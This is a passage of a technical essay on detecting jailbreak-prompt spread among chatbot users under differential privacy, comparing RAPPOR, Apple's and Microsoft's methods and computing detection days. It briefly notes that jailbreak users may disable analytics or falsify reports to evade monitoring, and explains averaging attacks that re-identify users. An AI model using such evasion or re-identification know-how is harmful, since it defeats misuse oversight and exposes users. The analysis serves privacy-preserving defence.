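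Hsu and colleagues explain why in their proof. Suppose each user flips a fair coin to decide whether they hold an item. Before a user reports, the collector puts the chance that they hold it at 50%. At epsilon 1, no report can move that chance below 26.9% or above 73.1%. The users' coins are independent and remain so given the reports, so the true total still varies by an amount proportional to √n, whatever the collector does with the reports. For ten million users, the remaining standard deviation is at least 1,400.

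*Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) also covers a population in which almost nobody uses a jailbreak, which is quite unlike a population of coin flippers. It proves that a local protocol cannot reliably distinguish a population in which nobody holds the item from one in which about √n people do. Questioning users in several rounds can lower this bound by at most a factor that grows roughly with the number of rounds.

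A larger service can therefore detect items held by a smaller share of its users, but each tenfold drop in that share takes 100 times as many reports. At an epsilon of about 1.1, Erlingsson and colleagues estimate that detecting an item takes a million reports if 1% of users hold it, 100 million if 0.1% do, and ten billion if 0.01% do.

### What Chrome did with RAPPOR

*Prochlo* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) looks back on three years of running RAPPOR. Dozens of engineers had used the system for hundreds of purposes, and it had processed up to billions of reports a day. In a substantial fraction of cases, the engineers could not get a useful signal. In practice the noise was about ten times the theoretical minimum, so an analysis of a billion reports could miss something that a million of them had in common. Engineers also found the data frustrating because they could not explore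 it or check individual reports by hand.

A developer can reduce the noise by analyzing fewer reports at a time. For example, if everyone using a jailbreak belongs to one language community of a million users, analyzing only that community's reports cuts the noise by a factor of about 3.2 compared with analyzing reports from ten million users. This is safe if the developer is allowed to know each user's language anyway. Bittau and colleagues warn that grouping reports can greatly weaken privacy if the groups reveal something sensitive.

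Chrome also used weaker privacy protection for metrics with less data. The list of RAPPOR metrics from Chromium (2015), the open-source project behind Chrome, includes a reduced-noise setting for metrics with fewer than 500,000 reports a day. Wang and colleagues calculate a long-term epsilon of 4.39 at the normal setting and 7.78 at the reduced-noise setting. Engineers needed approval from Chrome's privacy team to use the reduced-noise setting.

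Chrome eventually dropped RAPPOR. *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code* (Kochi, 2018) deleted it from two features because their developers had switched to another of Chrome's measurement systems. Chromium's *Remove Rappor docs* later removed the documentation because RAPPOR "no longer exists in Chromium."

Newer analytics code from Chromium (2024) instead encrypts the browser's reports so that only a trusted execution environment can decrypt them. Such an environment is hardware that runs a known program on data that the machine's operator is not meant to see. A filter then holds back any event that too few users share.

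### The jailbreak on day 4 or 5

In the running example, where a template's use doubles daily among ten million users, collecting a yes/no report about the template from each user gives a count with a standard deviation of about 3,030 users at epsilon 1. Local hashing lets the developer count any number of listed templates from the same reports, but it doubles the standard deviation to about 6,070.

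A longer list also needs a higher alarm threshold. With 1,000 unused templates on the list, a threshold of three standard deviations would cause more than one false alarm a day, while five standard deviations would cause about one a decade.

For the yes/no question, the five-standard-deviation alarm threshold is about 15,200 users. The template has 16,000 users on day 4, so it has about a 60% chance of setting off the alarm that day and is almost certain to do so on day 5. For local hashing, the threshold is about 30,300 users, so the template has about a 60% chance of detection on day 5 and is almost certain to be detected on day 6.

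Even then, the signal is faint. On day 5, with local hashing, about 2.69 million of the ten million reports would support the template if nobody used it, and its 32,000 users add only about 7,400 more.

Raising epsilon to 4 cuts the noise by a factor of seven, to a standard deviation of about 436 users for the yes/no question and 872 for local hashing. Detection then becomes likely on day 2 or day 3. But a yes now reveals much more about the user who sent it, because it multiplies the odds that they tried the jailbreak by 55. If 1 user in 5,000 has tried it, two independent yeses from the same person raise the chance that this person did from 0.02% to 37%.

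A developer may also want to know whether a template is spreading, which is harder to detect than whether people are using it. The estimated rise is the difference between two daily estimates. If devices draw fresh noise each day, the variances of the two estimates add, so the standard deviation of the estimated rise is 1.41 times that of a single day's estimate. When use doubles daily, the rise since yesterday is also only half of today's level. An alarm for spread therefore comes one or two days later than an alarm for use, with an average delay of about a day and a half.

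| Method | Epsilon | Standard deviation of one day's count | Day the level is likely to show | Day the rise is likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | 1 | 3,030 | 4 | 6 |
| Local hashing | 1 | 6,070 | 5 | 7 |
| Yes/no question | 4 | 436 | 2 | 3 |
| Local hashing | 4 | 872 | 3 | 4 |

The difference matters more for a template that is already popular. Suppose 100,000 people use an old role-play prompt every day, and one day another 20,000 start using it for something harmful. With local hashing at epsilon 1, the developer could not confirm a rise of less than about 42,900 users. In the central model, the noise in the measured rise would have a standard deviation of 2 users.

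These figures are also based on each user having one item to report. If the jailbreak is one of ten prompts a user sent that day and the device reports one at random, the template's count falls to a tenth, and detection is delayed by more than three days.

### Only the items on the list

A frequency oracle estimates the frequency only of items that someone thinks to ask about. Google could assemble a list of plausible homepages, but a developer looking for new misuse has no such list. There are also too many possible texts to ask about each one. Wang, Li and Jha (2017), in *Locally Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Identification*, note that even 16-byte strings, about two or three words long, have 2¹²⁸ possible values.

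However, staff can add items to the list after the reports come in. With RAPPOR or local hashing, the device encodes whatever item it has, so the server can test new candidates against old reports without further loss of privacy. If staff find the template on a forum on day 8, they can check the week's reports and would almost certainly see that it had passed the alarm level by day 6. This wouldn't work with a yes/no question, because the devices would have needed the template in advance.

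So local reports can show how far a known jailbreak has spread, and roughly when it began to spread quickly, but only after someone has found it. Finding an unlisted string from local reports requires a separate search, which Apple tried for new words typed on its keyboards.

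## Apple's keyboard: finding new words through local privacy

A keyboard that corrects spelling needs to learn the new words people type, which nobody can list in advance. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, published in December 2017, describes how the company finds these words on iPhones and Macs. Only devices whose users agree to share analytics send reports. Each device randomizes its reports and sends a limited number of them once a day, without a device identifier. Apple's server discards the IP addresses.

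### The count-mean sketch

Apple's frequency oracle for new words is the count-mean sketch. It uses 2,048 hash functions, each mapping any word to one of 1,024 positions. A device picks one function at random and makes a row of 1,024 bits, all 0 except a 1 at the word's position. It then flips each bit with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is 26.9% at epsilon 2, and sends the row along with the hash function's number.

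The server keeps a table with one row for each hash function and adds every report to the matching row, after correcting for the flips. To estimate a word's count, it looks up the word's position in each row, averages the entries, and subtracts what other words contribute by landing on the same positions. With m positions and n reports, the variance for a rare word is about

n × (e^(ε/2) / (e^(ε/2) − 1)² + 1/m).

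At epsilon 1 the variance is 3.92n, the same as for symmetric unary encoding, but each report is 1,024 bits regardless of the number of words. Apple also built a version that sends a single bit, and used it at epsilon 4 to find websites that drain batteries. Apple calls the loss of accuracy small, but at epsilon 4 its formulas give a standard deviation about 2.4 times that of the 1,024-bit version.

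### Word fragments joined by a hash

The sketch can still only estimate how often people type a word that someone has specified, and there are 26¹⁰, or 141 trillion, possible strings of ten letters, too many to check one by one. Apple's Sequence Fragment Puzzle algorithm therefore looks for pieces of words. If many people type a word, at least as many type its third and fourth letters in those positions.

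The device cuts or pads the word to ten characters and picks one of the word's five two-letter fragments at random. It also hashes the whole word to one of 256 values and attaches that value to the fragment. In Apple's example, the word is "Despacito", the fragment is "sp" and the hash is 97. The device sends a randomized report of the whole word, a randomized report of "sp" with 97, and the fragment's position, which it does not randomize.

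For each of the five positions, the server estimates how many devices hold each combination of fragment and hash. With 26 letters there are about 173,000 combinations per position, few enough for the server to check them all. It keeps the most common ones and joins fragments that have the same hash into candidate words. Finally, it looks up each candidate in the whole-word reports.

The hash keeps the server from joining fragments of different words, unless those words happen to share one of the 256 hash values. Without the hash, if 100 words were popular and each had different fragments, the server could combine those fragments into 100⁵, or ten billion, strings.

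Apple set epsilon at 2 for the whole word and 6 for the fragment, for a total of 8 per reported word. With 100 million reports, the formula above gives a standard deviation of about 9,600 for a word's count and about 5,300 for a fragment's. The fragment's is smaller because it has more of the epsilon, even though each position gets only a fifth of the reports.

The method found words in several languages, including English, French and Spanish. On English keyboards, they included abbreviations such as "wyd" and "idc", slang such as "bruh" and "tryna", and names in the news such as "Mayweather" and "Moana". It also found incomplete words such as "lov", "th" and "kno". Apple worked out that people were accidentally tapping the prediction that holds the letters typed so far, which put a space where the last letter should have been. The method can therefore reveal behaviour that its designers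 weren't looking for. The paper gives only examples, and doesn't report how many detections were false or how many people had to type a word before the method found it.

An epsilon of 8 is also weak protection, because in the worst case one report multiplies the odds that a user typed a particular word by almost 3,000.

### RAPPOR's pairs of fragments

Google's researchers had already extended RAPPOR to strings that aren't on a predefined list in *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (Fanti, Pihur and Erlingsson, 2015). Each device reports the whole string and two fragments from random positions, using a third of the epsilon for each report. The server estimates which pairs of fragments often occur together and links them. A string becomes a candidate only if all its fragments are linked to each other. In the paper's example, the fragments of "rabbit" and "hermit", plus one false link, also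 produce "hebbit", which the whole-string reports then rule out.

Fanti and colleagues tested this on 100,000 simulated users who held 100 different strings among them. The method found the seven most common strings without a list of candidates, while RAPPOR found 17 when given one.

The method has trouble with longer strings because the number of pairs grows quickly. *Locally Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Identification*, by Wang and colleagues, points out that a string of 16 fragments has 120 pairs of positions, so less than 1% of users report on any one pair. Apple's hash avoids this problem because each device needs to report only one fragment.

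### Growing a string from its beginning

The prefix-extending method of Wang and colleagues finds the common beginnings of strings and lengthens them step by step, so it does not have to match separate pieces.

In the running example of a jailbreak that doubles every day, suppose each device turns the template it used into a 64-bit code. The developer splits the ten million users at random into eight groups. Devices in group 1 report the first 8 bits of their code, those in group 2 the first 16, and so on up to group 8, which reports all 64. Every device uses local hashing at epsilon 1.

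The server starts with group 1 and estimates the count of each of the 256 possible beginnings. It keeps those whose counts are above an alarm level, extends each one by 8 bits in all 256 possible ways, and tests these longer beginnings with group 2's reports. After eight steps it has complete codes. With 100 survivors at each step, it would test about 180,000 beginnings, compared with 18 billion billion possible codes.

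However, each step uses only an eighth of the users, which makes the estimates noisier. With 1.25 million reports, the standard deviation within a group is about 2,150. Multiplying by eight to estimate the count for all users gives 17,200, compared with 6,070 when everyone reports on a listed template. An alarm level of five standard deviations is about 85,800 users. The template has 64,000 users on day 6 and almost no chance of passing all eight steps. On day 7 it has 128,000 users and about a 94% chance of passing all eight.

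The developer could instead have all ten million users answer all eight questions, using an eighth of the epsilon for each, but the estimates would be much noisier. When epsilon is small, cutting it to an eighth makes the noise in each estimate about eight times as large, while cutting the number of users to an eighth makes it only √8, or about 2.8, times as large. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the users rather than the epsilon, and using as few groups as the server's computing power allows.

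| Method | Standard deviation | Alarm level | Day the template is likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template already listed, local hashing | 6,070 | 30,300 | 5 |
| Unlisted, 8 groups, 8 bits per step | 17,200 | 85,800 | 7 |
| Unlisted, 64 groups, 1 bit per step | 48,500 | 243,000 | 9 |
| Unlisted, all users answer 8 questions at epsilon 1/8 | 50,600 | 253,000 | 9 |

Four groups with 16 bits per step would lower the standard deviation to 12,100, but the server would have to test 256 times as many beginnings for each survivor.

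Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the advice about groups. They looked for the 16 most common addresses in a dataset of 1.2 million website visits, at epsilon 4. The prefix-extending method identified more than ten, while improved versions of RAPPOR's pair method and of another earlier method identified two each. In a simulation with a million users and 64-bit strings at epsilon 0.9, lengthening the steps from 2 bits to 10 raised the prefix-extending method's accuracy score from 0.4 to 0.8.

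### Reading the string bit by bit

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Locally Private Heavy Hitters*, developed two methods with proven limits on their errors. One of them, TreeHist, also builds strings from the beginning, but one bit at a time. Each device sends two randomized bits, one about a prefix of its item, cut to a randomly assigned length, and one about the whole item. The server discards every prefix too rare to belong to a common item, then uses the whole-item bits to estimate the counts of the remaining items.

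Bitstogram recovers all the bits of an item in parallel. A hash function sorts items into enough buckets that two common items rarely land in the same one. Suppose the template's code lands in bucket 812 and its fifth bit is 1. Then "bucket 812, fifth bit 1" has many more users than "bucket 812, fifth bit 0". The server makes this comparison for each bit to recover the whole code.

TreeHist and Bitstogram made the calculations manageable because the server needs a number of steps roughly proportional to n, the number of users. The best earlier method with a proven error limit needed a number proportional to n^2.5, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps for ten million users.

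Bassily and colleagues tested TreeHist on ten million words sampled from the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts, and cut or padded each word to six letters. They set epsilon at 2 and counted a word as common if it made up at least 0.47% of the sample, or about 47,400 occurrences. The method found 86% of the common words, but only 24% of the words it reported were common. On synthetic data with 93 different strings, it found 95% of the common strings, and 36% of the strings it reported were common.

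They suggest that someone who knows English can remove the false words. A developer couldn't do that with 64-bit codes, because a false code looks just like a real one. The developer would instead need a higher alarm level, which would delay detection.

### The price of not having a list

Even with unlimited computing power, a developer without a list would need more users to detect an item. If the developer could use a frequency oracle on everyone's reports to estimate counts for all 2⁶⁴ codes, each code would have its own chance of a false alarm. Keeping false alarms as rare as with 1,000 listed templates would require a threshold of about ten standard deviations instead of five. Detection would then take about 60,000 users, so the developer would probably detect the template on day 6.

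In the running example, the lack of a list delays detection from day 5 to day 6 because there are so many possible codes. No server can test them all, so the developer has to split the users into groups, which delays detection to day 7.

For d possible items, this alarm level grows with the square root of log d. Doubling the length of the code from 64 to 128 bits doubles log d and raises the level by about 40%. A cleverer method can't avoid this cost. Bun, Nelson and Stemmer (2017), in *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy*, cite a proof by Bassily and Smith that the worst-case error of any local method of this kind is at least of order

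√(n log d) / ε.

Bitstogram reaches this limit if the developer accepts a fixed chance of failure, while TreeHist misses it by a factor of about √(log n). Two common items may land in the same bucket, so Bitstogram has to repeat its search with new hash functions to make failure very unlikely, which adds noise.

Bun and colleagues removed that extra error with a method called PrivateExpanderSketch. It uses a different hash function for each part of the item, so a collision usually spoils only a few parts. It also encodes each item with an error-correcting code, whose redundancy lets the server restore the spoiled parts. The error is of order √(n log(d/β))/ε, where β is the chance of failure, and Bun and colleagues prove that no local method of this kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

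### Why devices cannot use the search-log threshold

In the central model, the stability-based histogram needed only about 19 users to find an unlisted template, because the program had access to the items that occurred and delta was above zero.

In the local model, each device has to randomize its report so that any other item could have produced it with a similar probability. The server therefore gets some apparent support for every possible code, including codes that no device holds, so nobody can see which items are missing.

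A positive delta does little to change this. Suppose each device revealed its true item outright with probability 10⁻⁸. Among ten million users, that would happen about once every ten days, too rarely to help find a popular template.

Bun and colleagues proved a much more general result about local protocols that fix all their questions in advance. If such a protocol has an epsilon of at most 1/4 and a delta far below 1/n, they show how to convert it into one with a delta of zero, nearly the same accuracy, and an epsilon at most ten times as large.

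The conversion starts with a short public list of sample reports for each user, generated by running the original protocol on a dummy item. For each sample, the user's device calculates how much more or less likely the protocol would have been to produce it from the user's real item than from the dummy. The device then picks a sample at random, favouring those that the real item makes more likely, and sends only its position in the list. If a sample would reveal too much, the device treats it as equally likely for both items. Such samples are rare when delta is small, so this hardly affects the results.

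A nonzero delta might therefore improve the constants, but it cannot remove the √n or the log d from the error. Bassily and Smith's lower bound also holds for a small delta.

### Emoji prompts and synthetic emails

Apple continued to work on word discovery, and *Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics* tests improved methods for finding the most frequent words in a Reddit dataset. In 2025 Apple described how it learns from prompts to generative AI. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) connects this to Apple's difficulty collecting enough training data for its language models while protecting users' privacy.

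The first method is for Genmoji, a feature that draws a new emoji from a short description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple explains that it polls randomly chosen devices to learn whether a particular prompt fragment has appeared on them. A device may return the true answer, a different fragment chosen at random, or a report of no match. Only users who share analytics take part, and the answers include no IP address or account ID.

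Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before it can be discovered. That is far fewer than the 85,800 users needed in the running example, but the post doesn't give epsilon or the number of devices polled. With local hashing at epsilon 4, 500 users would stand out by five standard deviations only if Apple polled at most about 130,000 devices, in which case they would be 0.4% of the total. "Hundreds" is a minimum for privacy, and Apple may still miss a term that hundreds of its customers use.

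Apple also planned to use this approach for image tools and for Writing Tools, which helps users edit text. But it found that methods for short prompts don't work well on whole emails, so it developed a different method for longer text.

A language model writes many synthetic messages on a range of topics without seeing any user's email. One might be an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as its topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its user's recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them. It reports its choice under differential privacy, so Apple learns which messages are chosen most often without learning any one device's choice. If many devices choose the tennis message,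 the next round can include versions about soccer or other sports.

In its privacy notice for Apple Intelligence, Apple tells users who share analytics that it may collect aggregated trends about the content these AI features process. Users can turn this sharing off at any time.

### From emoji prompts to jailbreaks

A Genmoji prompt is a few words long, but an average jailbreak is 555 tokens, or about 8,660 bits. Reconstructing it 8 bits at a time would take 1,083 groups of users, and the estimated count would have a standard deviation of about 200,000. The jailbreak would probably go undetected until day 11, when two million people would be using it.

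Shortening the jailbreak to a 64-bit hash restores detection on day 7, but the developer gets only a code, not the text. Many of the popular codes would belong to harmless prompts, and the developer couldn't tell from the codes which ones to investigate. The developer could compare them with hashes of jailbreaks found on forums, but could instead have put those jailbreaks on a list, and detecting a listed jailbreak takes fewer users. It would be better for devices to report a short readable label, as long as a model on the device can describe a new misuse consistently.

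I think the synthetic-text method is the more promising of Apple's two approaches for detecting jailbreaks. A developer could have a model write a thousand possible misuse prompts and ask devices which one is closest to what their users typed. Reworded versions of a jailbreak would usually be closest to the same synthetic prompt, so they would be counted together, whereas hashing counts them separately. The developer would also have a list of candidates from the start, which avoids most of the difficulty of discovering unknown prompts, and could try variations on the popular ones in later rounds.

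But this finds only misuse that resembles a prompt the model wrote. A device that must choose the closest prompt will choose one even when none fits, so a new attack would add to the count of an old one. Devices would need an option to report that nothing was close. If those reports increased, the developer would know that something new was happening, but not what it was.

Apple's reliance on volunteers is a bigger problem for misuse detection than for spelling. People who use jailbreaks have more reason than people who type "bruh" to turn analytics off or modify their software to send false reports. Suppose a quarter of all users share analytics, and jailbreak users are as willing to share as everyone else. In the eight-group search, the template needs about 172,000 users in the whole population to reach the alarm level, so it is detected on day 8 instead of day 7. If jailbreak users are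 only half as likely as others to share analytics, detection takes until day 9, when half a million people are using the template.

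## Daily reports from Apple and Windows devices: what repeated collection reveals

A misuse monitor has to run every day, so the epsilon of a single report doesn't measure how much privacy users lose over a month or a year. Apple's keyboard is a good example of how these losses add up. Apple announced in 2016 that it would collect some data under local differential privacy, but it did not disclose its epsilon. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked it out from the software.

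### What Apple's code allowed

Researchers decompiled the part of macOS that randomizes the data, traced it while it ran, and opened the database where a Mac keeps randomized records before sending some of them. They also edited the configuration files to see what each setting did. Each record had an epsilon of 1 or 2, but a device could send several records a day.

| Data | Epsilon per record | Records per day | Daily total |
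|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

Links into apps did not work on the Mac yet, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On iPhones running iOS 10.1.1, which sent one new word a day instead of two, the maximum was 14 a day.

The software granted a new allowance every day, with no lifetime limit, and carried over any unused amount. Tang and colleagues give the example of someone who types no emoji for 20 days, then in one day types two in each of ten languages. The device sends ten records that day and ten the next, so the emoji epsilon is 10 on each day instead of the nominal 1. A test version of iOS 11 raised the total epsilon permitted per day by at least 29.

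Wired reported that Apple disputed the assumption that it can link specific data to a specific user, while Korolova maintained that Apple's settings were weaker than researchers in the field usually accept. 9to5Mac quotes Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, as saying of epsilon values that "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee."

Adding up the epsilons gives the worst-case privacy loss, and only someone who knows which reports came from the same device can get near it. Apple had said that it collects no identifiers and periodically deletes the reports from its server. But users then depend on Apple to handle the reports properly, and the local model is supposed to protect users even if the collector mishandles them.

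### Averaging away the noise

Suppose a phone reports its answer to the same yes/no question every day using Warner's spinner at epsilon 1, with a fresh spin each time, and the true answer never changes. Each report is correct with probability 73.1%. Someone who has all the reports can guess the true answer by taking the majority, which is right 91% of the time after 7 days and 99.6% of the time after 30.

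The composition rule in *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the 30 reports a combined epsilon of 30. In their RAPPOR paper, Erlingsson and colleagues give an example in which one person answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times. Each answer is true 75% of the time, and 75 of the answers are yes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true answer is no is about 1 in 10²⁴.

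When a behaviour is rare, the majority rule alone flags too many people by mistake. If 1 user in 5,000 uses a jailbreak every day, the rule wrongly flags about 0.4% of the others, or 19 people for each person who does use it. But the collector can also consider the size of the majority. Each yes multiplies the odds that a person uses the jailbreak by e, and each no divides them by e. A typical daily user of the jailbreak sends 22 yeses and 8 noes in 30 days, which multiplies the odds by e¹⁴, or 1.2 million. That raises the probability that this person uses the jailbreak from 1 in 5,000 to 99.6%.

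This attack requires linking one person's reports, which a chatbot login makes possible unless an intermediary removes the account from each report. *Amplification by Shuffling* (Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the intermediary strips the identifiers and shuffles reports from n people, epsilon falls by a factor on the order of √n against anyone who sees only the shuffled reports. The proof assumes that nothing else in the reports tells people apart. Apple's reports did not quite meet that condition, because each emoji or new-word record named the language and apparently the keyboard region. The intermediary still sees who sent each report, and only the original local epsilon limits what it can learn.

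### Storing the answer

RAPPOR's defence against averaging is memoization. However many reports the collector averages, it recovers only the stored row, which is itself noisy.

If a user alternates between two homepages, the collector can separate the odd reports from the even ones and recover both stored rows, although it still can't be certain which homepages they represent. Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledge that protection weakens when successive values are related. In their extreme example, daily reports of a user's age in days would eventually reveal that age, because it rises by one each day. They also note that someone with several devices or accounts may send several independently randomized versions of the same answer.

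Microsoft adapted memoization to numbers that vary a little from day to day. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes how Windows measures the time people spend in an app. Each device sends a single bit. At epsilon 1, the probability that the bit is 1 rises linearly from 26.9% if the user never opened the app to 73.1% for the maximum possible time.

The device rounds the usage time first, because the number of seconds changes every day and storing a separate bit for every possible number would not help much. In the simplest version, it picks a random cutoff once and keeps it. It rounds times below the cutoff to zero and times above it to the maximum, and stores one random bit for each of these two values. Somebody whose use varies between 30 and 40 minutes will rarely cross the cutoff, so the device keeps sending the same bit. Because the cutoffs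 differ from device to device, the rounding errors cancel out in the average, and Ding and colleagues prove that the rounding does not reduce accuracy.

They also point out that memoization violates differential privacy. When a device's stored answer changes, the collector knows for certain that the user's behaviour has changed, no matter how small epsilon is. They consider this leak limited for app use, because the change does not show what the behaviour was before or after.

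Nobody can use a new jailbreak before it exists, so every device starts by reporting its stored answer for "no". If the reported answer later changes, the user must have tried the jailbreak. At epsilon 1, the stored answers for "no" and "yes" differ on 61% of devices, so a collector that could link each device's reports could identify 61% of the jailbreak's users with certainty.

Windows obscures such changes by flipping each stored bit with 20% probability before sending it. This hides the exact time of a change, but averaging many reports still reveals that it happened. With 30 reports from before the change and 30 from after, a majority vote within each set recovers each stored bit more than 99.9% of the time.

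App use is fairly steady. In a dataset of 3 million users and two apps over 31 days, Ding and colleagues found that for each app, more than 2 million users had the same rounded usage value throughout. Depending on the rounding, between 1% and 5% of users had a pattern of changes that at most one other person shared.

Prompts change far more than app use does. If a user sends a different template each day, the device has no stored answer to reuse, so it sends 30 independently randomized reports in a month, and their privacy losses add up. When a template does come back, the stored answer can identify it. Ding and colleagues point out that if the stored answer is a long row of bits, a collector who learns the true value behind it on one day will recognize that value whenever the row reappears. They avoid this by having each device report on only a few randomly chosen values, so that many values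 produce the same bits.

Varying the prompts doesn't protect a person's habits either. Imperial College London describes an attack by Gadotti, Houssiau and others on the kind of sketch Apple uses for new words. The attacker sorts possible items into pools and uses many randomized reports from one person to infer which pool they prefer. If one pool held every known jailbreak template, someone who tried a different jailbreak each day would still favour that pool.

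### Local methods for data that change

A developer can also reduce each person's total epsilon by asking them less often. Suppose it asks a yes/no question about one listed template and wants each user's total epsilon over 32 days to be 1. It can assign each user at random to answer on a single day. About 312,500 of the ten million users then answer each day, and the daily estimate of how many of the ten million used the template has a standard deviation of about 17,200 users. In the running example of a template whose use doubles daily, an alarm set at five standard deviations goes off on day 7, compared with day 4 when everyone answers every day with an epsilon of 1 per answer.

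Erlingsson and colleagues designed a method for people whose answer changes only a few times. It divides the period into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 days, arranged as a binary tree so that each longer block consists of two blocks of half its length. Each device randomly picks one block length and one of its possible changes, such as the first time the user starts or stops using the jailbreak, and ignores the other changes. At the end of each block of the chosen length, it sends a random +1 or −1. +1 is more likely if the chosen change is a start in that block, −1 is more likely if it is a stop in that block, and otherwise the two are equally likely.

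The server adds up blocks to get the number of current users. For day 7 it adds the block for days 1 to 4, the block for days 5 and 6, and day 7 itself. A device has at most one block with anything to report, so its total epsilon stays at 1 however long the period is. The error is at most of order

k (log d)² √n / ε,

where d is the number of days and k is the largest number of changes per user that the method allows for. If someone changes more often, the device ignores the extra changes, which keeps the privacy guarantee intact but makes the count wrong.

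The formula looks good for long periods because the logarithm grows slowly, but the constants also matter. The table applies each plan to the same template and assumes that everyone who starts using the template continues.

| Plan for 32 days | Total epsilon per user | Standard deviation | Day the template is likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers daily at epsilon 1 | 32 | 3,030 | 4 |
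| Everyone answers daily at epsilon 1/32 | 1 | 101,000 | 9 |
| Each user answers on one random day | 1 | 17,200 | 7 |
| Tree, one change allowed | 1 | 31,600 on day 8 | 8 |
| Tree, two changes allowed | 1 | 89,500 on day 9 | 9 |

By the same calculation, even with only one change allowed, the tree does not outperform random days until there are about a thousand reporting periods, or almost three years of daily collection.

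*Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (Joseph, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) describes a method meant to use up epsilon only when the overall statistics change. The server publishes an estimate, and devices vote, with randomized answers, on whether it is out of date. If a device's data have changed greatly since the server last updated the estimate, the device votes in every period, while a less certain device votes only in some. The server collects new data only if enough devices vote for it. Each device can send only a limited number of truthful messages, after which it sends pure noise, so the privacy guarantee holds whatever users do.

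The accuracy guarantee depends on stronger assumptions. Users must belong to groups that behave alike, each group's behaviour must change rarely, and every user must produce a lot of data in each period. Joseph and colleagues give a minimum size for the smallest group. With ten million users in two groups, a year of daily periods, an epsilon of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, that minimum is about 85,000 people. The template does not have that many users until day 7. The data requirement is even harder to meet. Leaving out logarithmic factors, estimating a share to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 observations per user per period, and nobody sends a chatbot that many prompts a day. A jailbreak that doubles daily also changes the statistics every day, which violates the assumption that changes are rare.

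The method extends to counts of many listed items, under similar conditions. *Local Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection in Data Streams with Bounded Memory* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different problem, which is how to keep a running list of the most common items when the server cannot store a count for each one. On a domain of 41,270 items, its methods needed about 2,300 times less memory than the baselines. The privacy guarantee covers each report separately, so a person's total epsilon still grows with every prompt they send.

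Li and colleagues' server keeps a fixed number of counters. When a report names an item that has no counter, the server lowers the smallest count by 1 with probability 1.08^(−c), where c is that count. This stops a stream of rare items from displacing common ones, but it also keeps out new items. Once the smallest count reaches 200, it takes about five million such reports to lower it by 1. A developer who wants to see new misuse would have to restart the counters often, or use the variant that keeps extra small counters for items that may become common.

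### A year of daily tables

In the central model, a program can publish a thresholded table every day, like the one for search queries, with much less privacy loss. Suppose each user contributes one item a day and each table has an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸. An item then needs about 178 users to appear, according to the threshold formula for such tables.

Simple addition gives a year of these tables an epsilon of 36.5. A sharper rule called advanced composition gives a smaller figure. It uses the fact that the actual loss from each release is random. Some outputs point towards a person's presence in the data and others away from it, so over many releases the losses partly cancel. For k releases, each with privacy loss ε, the total is

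ε′ = ε √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ′ is an extra allowance for the rare case in which the losses happen to line up. With 365 releases at 0.1 and δ′ at 10⁻⁸, the first term is 11.6 and the second is 3.8, for a total of 15.4.

| Daily epsilon | Users needed | Year's epsilon by addition | Year's epsilon by advanced composition | Template likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 365 | 743 | Six days before day 1 |
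| 0.1 | 178 | 36.5 | 15.4 | Three days before day 1 |
| 0.01 | 1,774 | 3.65 | 1.2 | Day 1 |

Both columns are valid upper limits, so a developer can use whichever is lower. Advanced composition helps only when each release has a small epsilon, because otherwise the second term, which grows in proportion to k, soon dominates.

The last row is the most useful for a misuse monitor. A template that doubles daily still appears on day 1, when it has 2,000 users, and a year of tables adds up to an epsilon of only 1.2 per user. With a local yes/no question at a daily epsilon of 0.01, the estimated count would have a standard deviation of about 316,000 users, and the monitor would not detect the template until day 11.

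The deltas add up too. A year of daily releases at 10⁻⁸ each, plus δ′, comes to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. That is too high for ten million users, since delta should be well below one in ten million. Keeping the year's total at 10⁻⁸ requires a daily delta of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. In the middle row, this raises the threshold from 178 users to 244 and the year's epsilon to 15.7. The template probably still appears three days before day 1.

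### Running totals

Daily tables miss misuse that continues at a low rate. A pattern that appears in ten conversations a day never reaches a threshold of 178, even though it adds up to 3,650 conversations in a year. To find it, the developer needs a running total, and publishing that total daily reuses the old data each time.

Dwork and others, and Chan and others, developed the binary tree of blocks for this problem in the central model, where the program adds noise to each block's count once and builds every running total from those noisy counts. *Differentially Private Histograms under Continual Observation* (Rivera Cardoso and Rogers, 2021) gives a version with normally distributed noise. Over 365 days, one conversation affects at most nine blocks, and each running total is the sum of at most nine. At an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁸ for each conversation, the standard deviation of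 the running total never exceeds about 55, compared with about 117 if the program added new noise to a fresh total every day. Over ten years, the two figures are 74 and 371. Splitting each block into more than two parts can cut the tree's noise by about another 15%.

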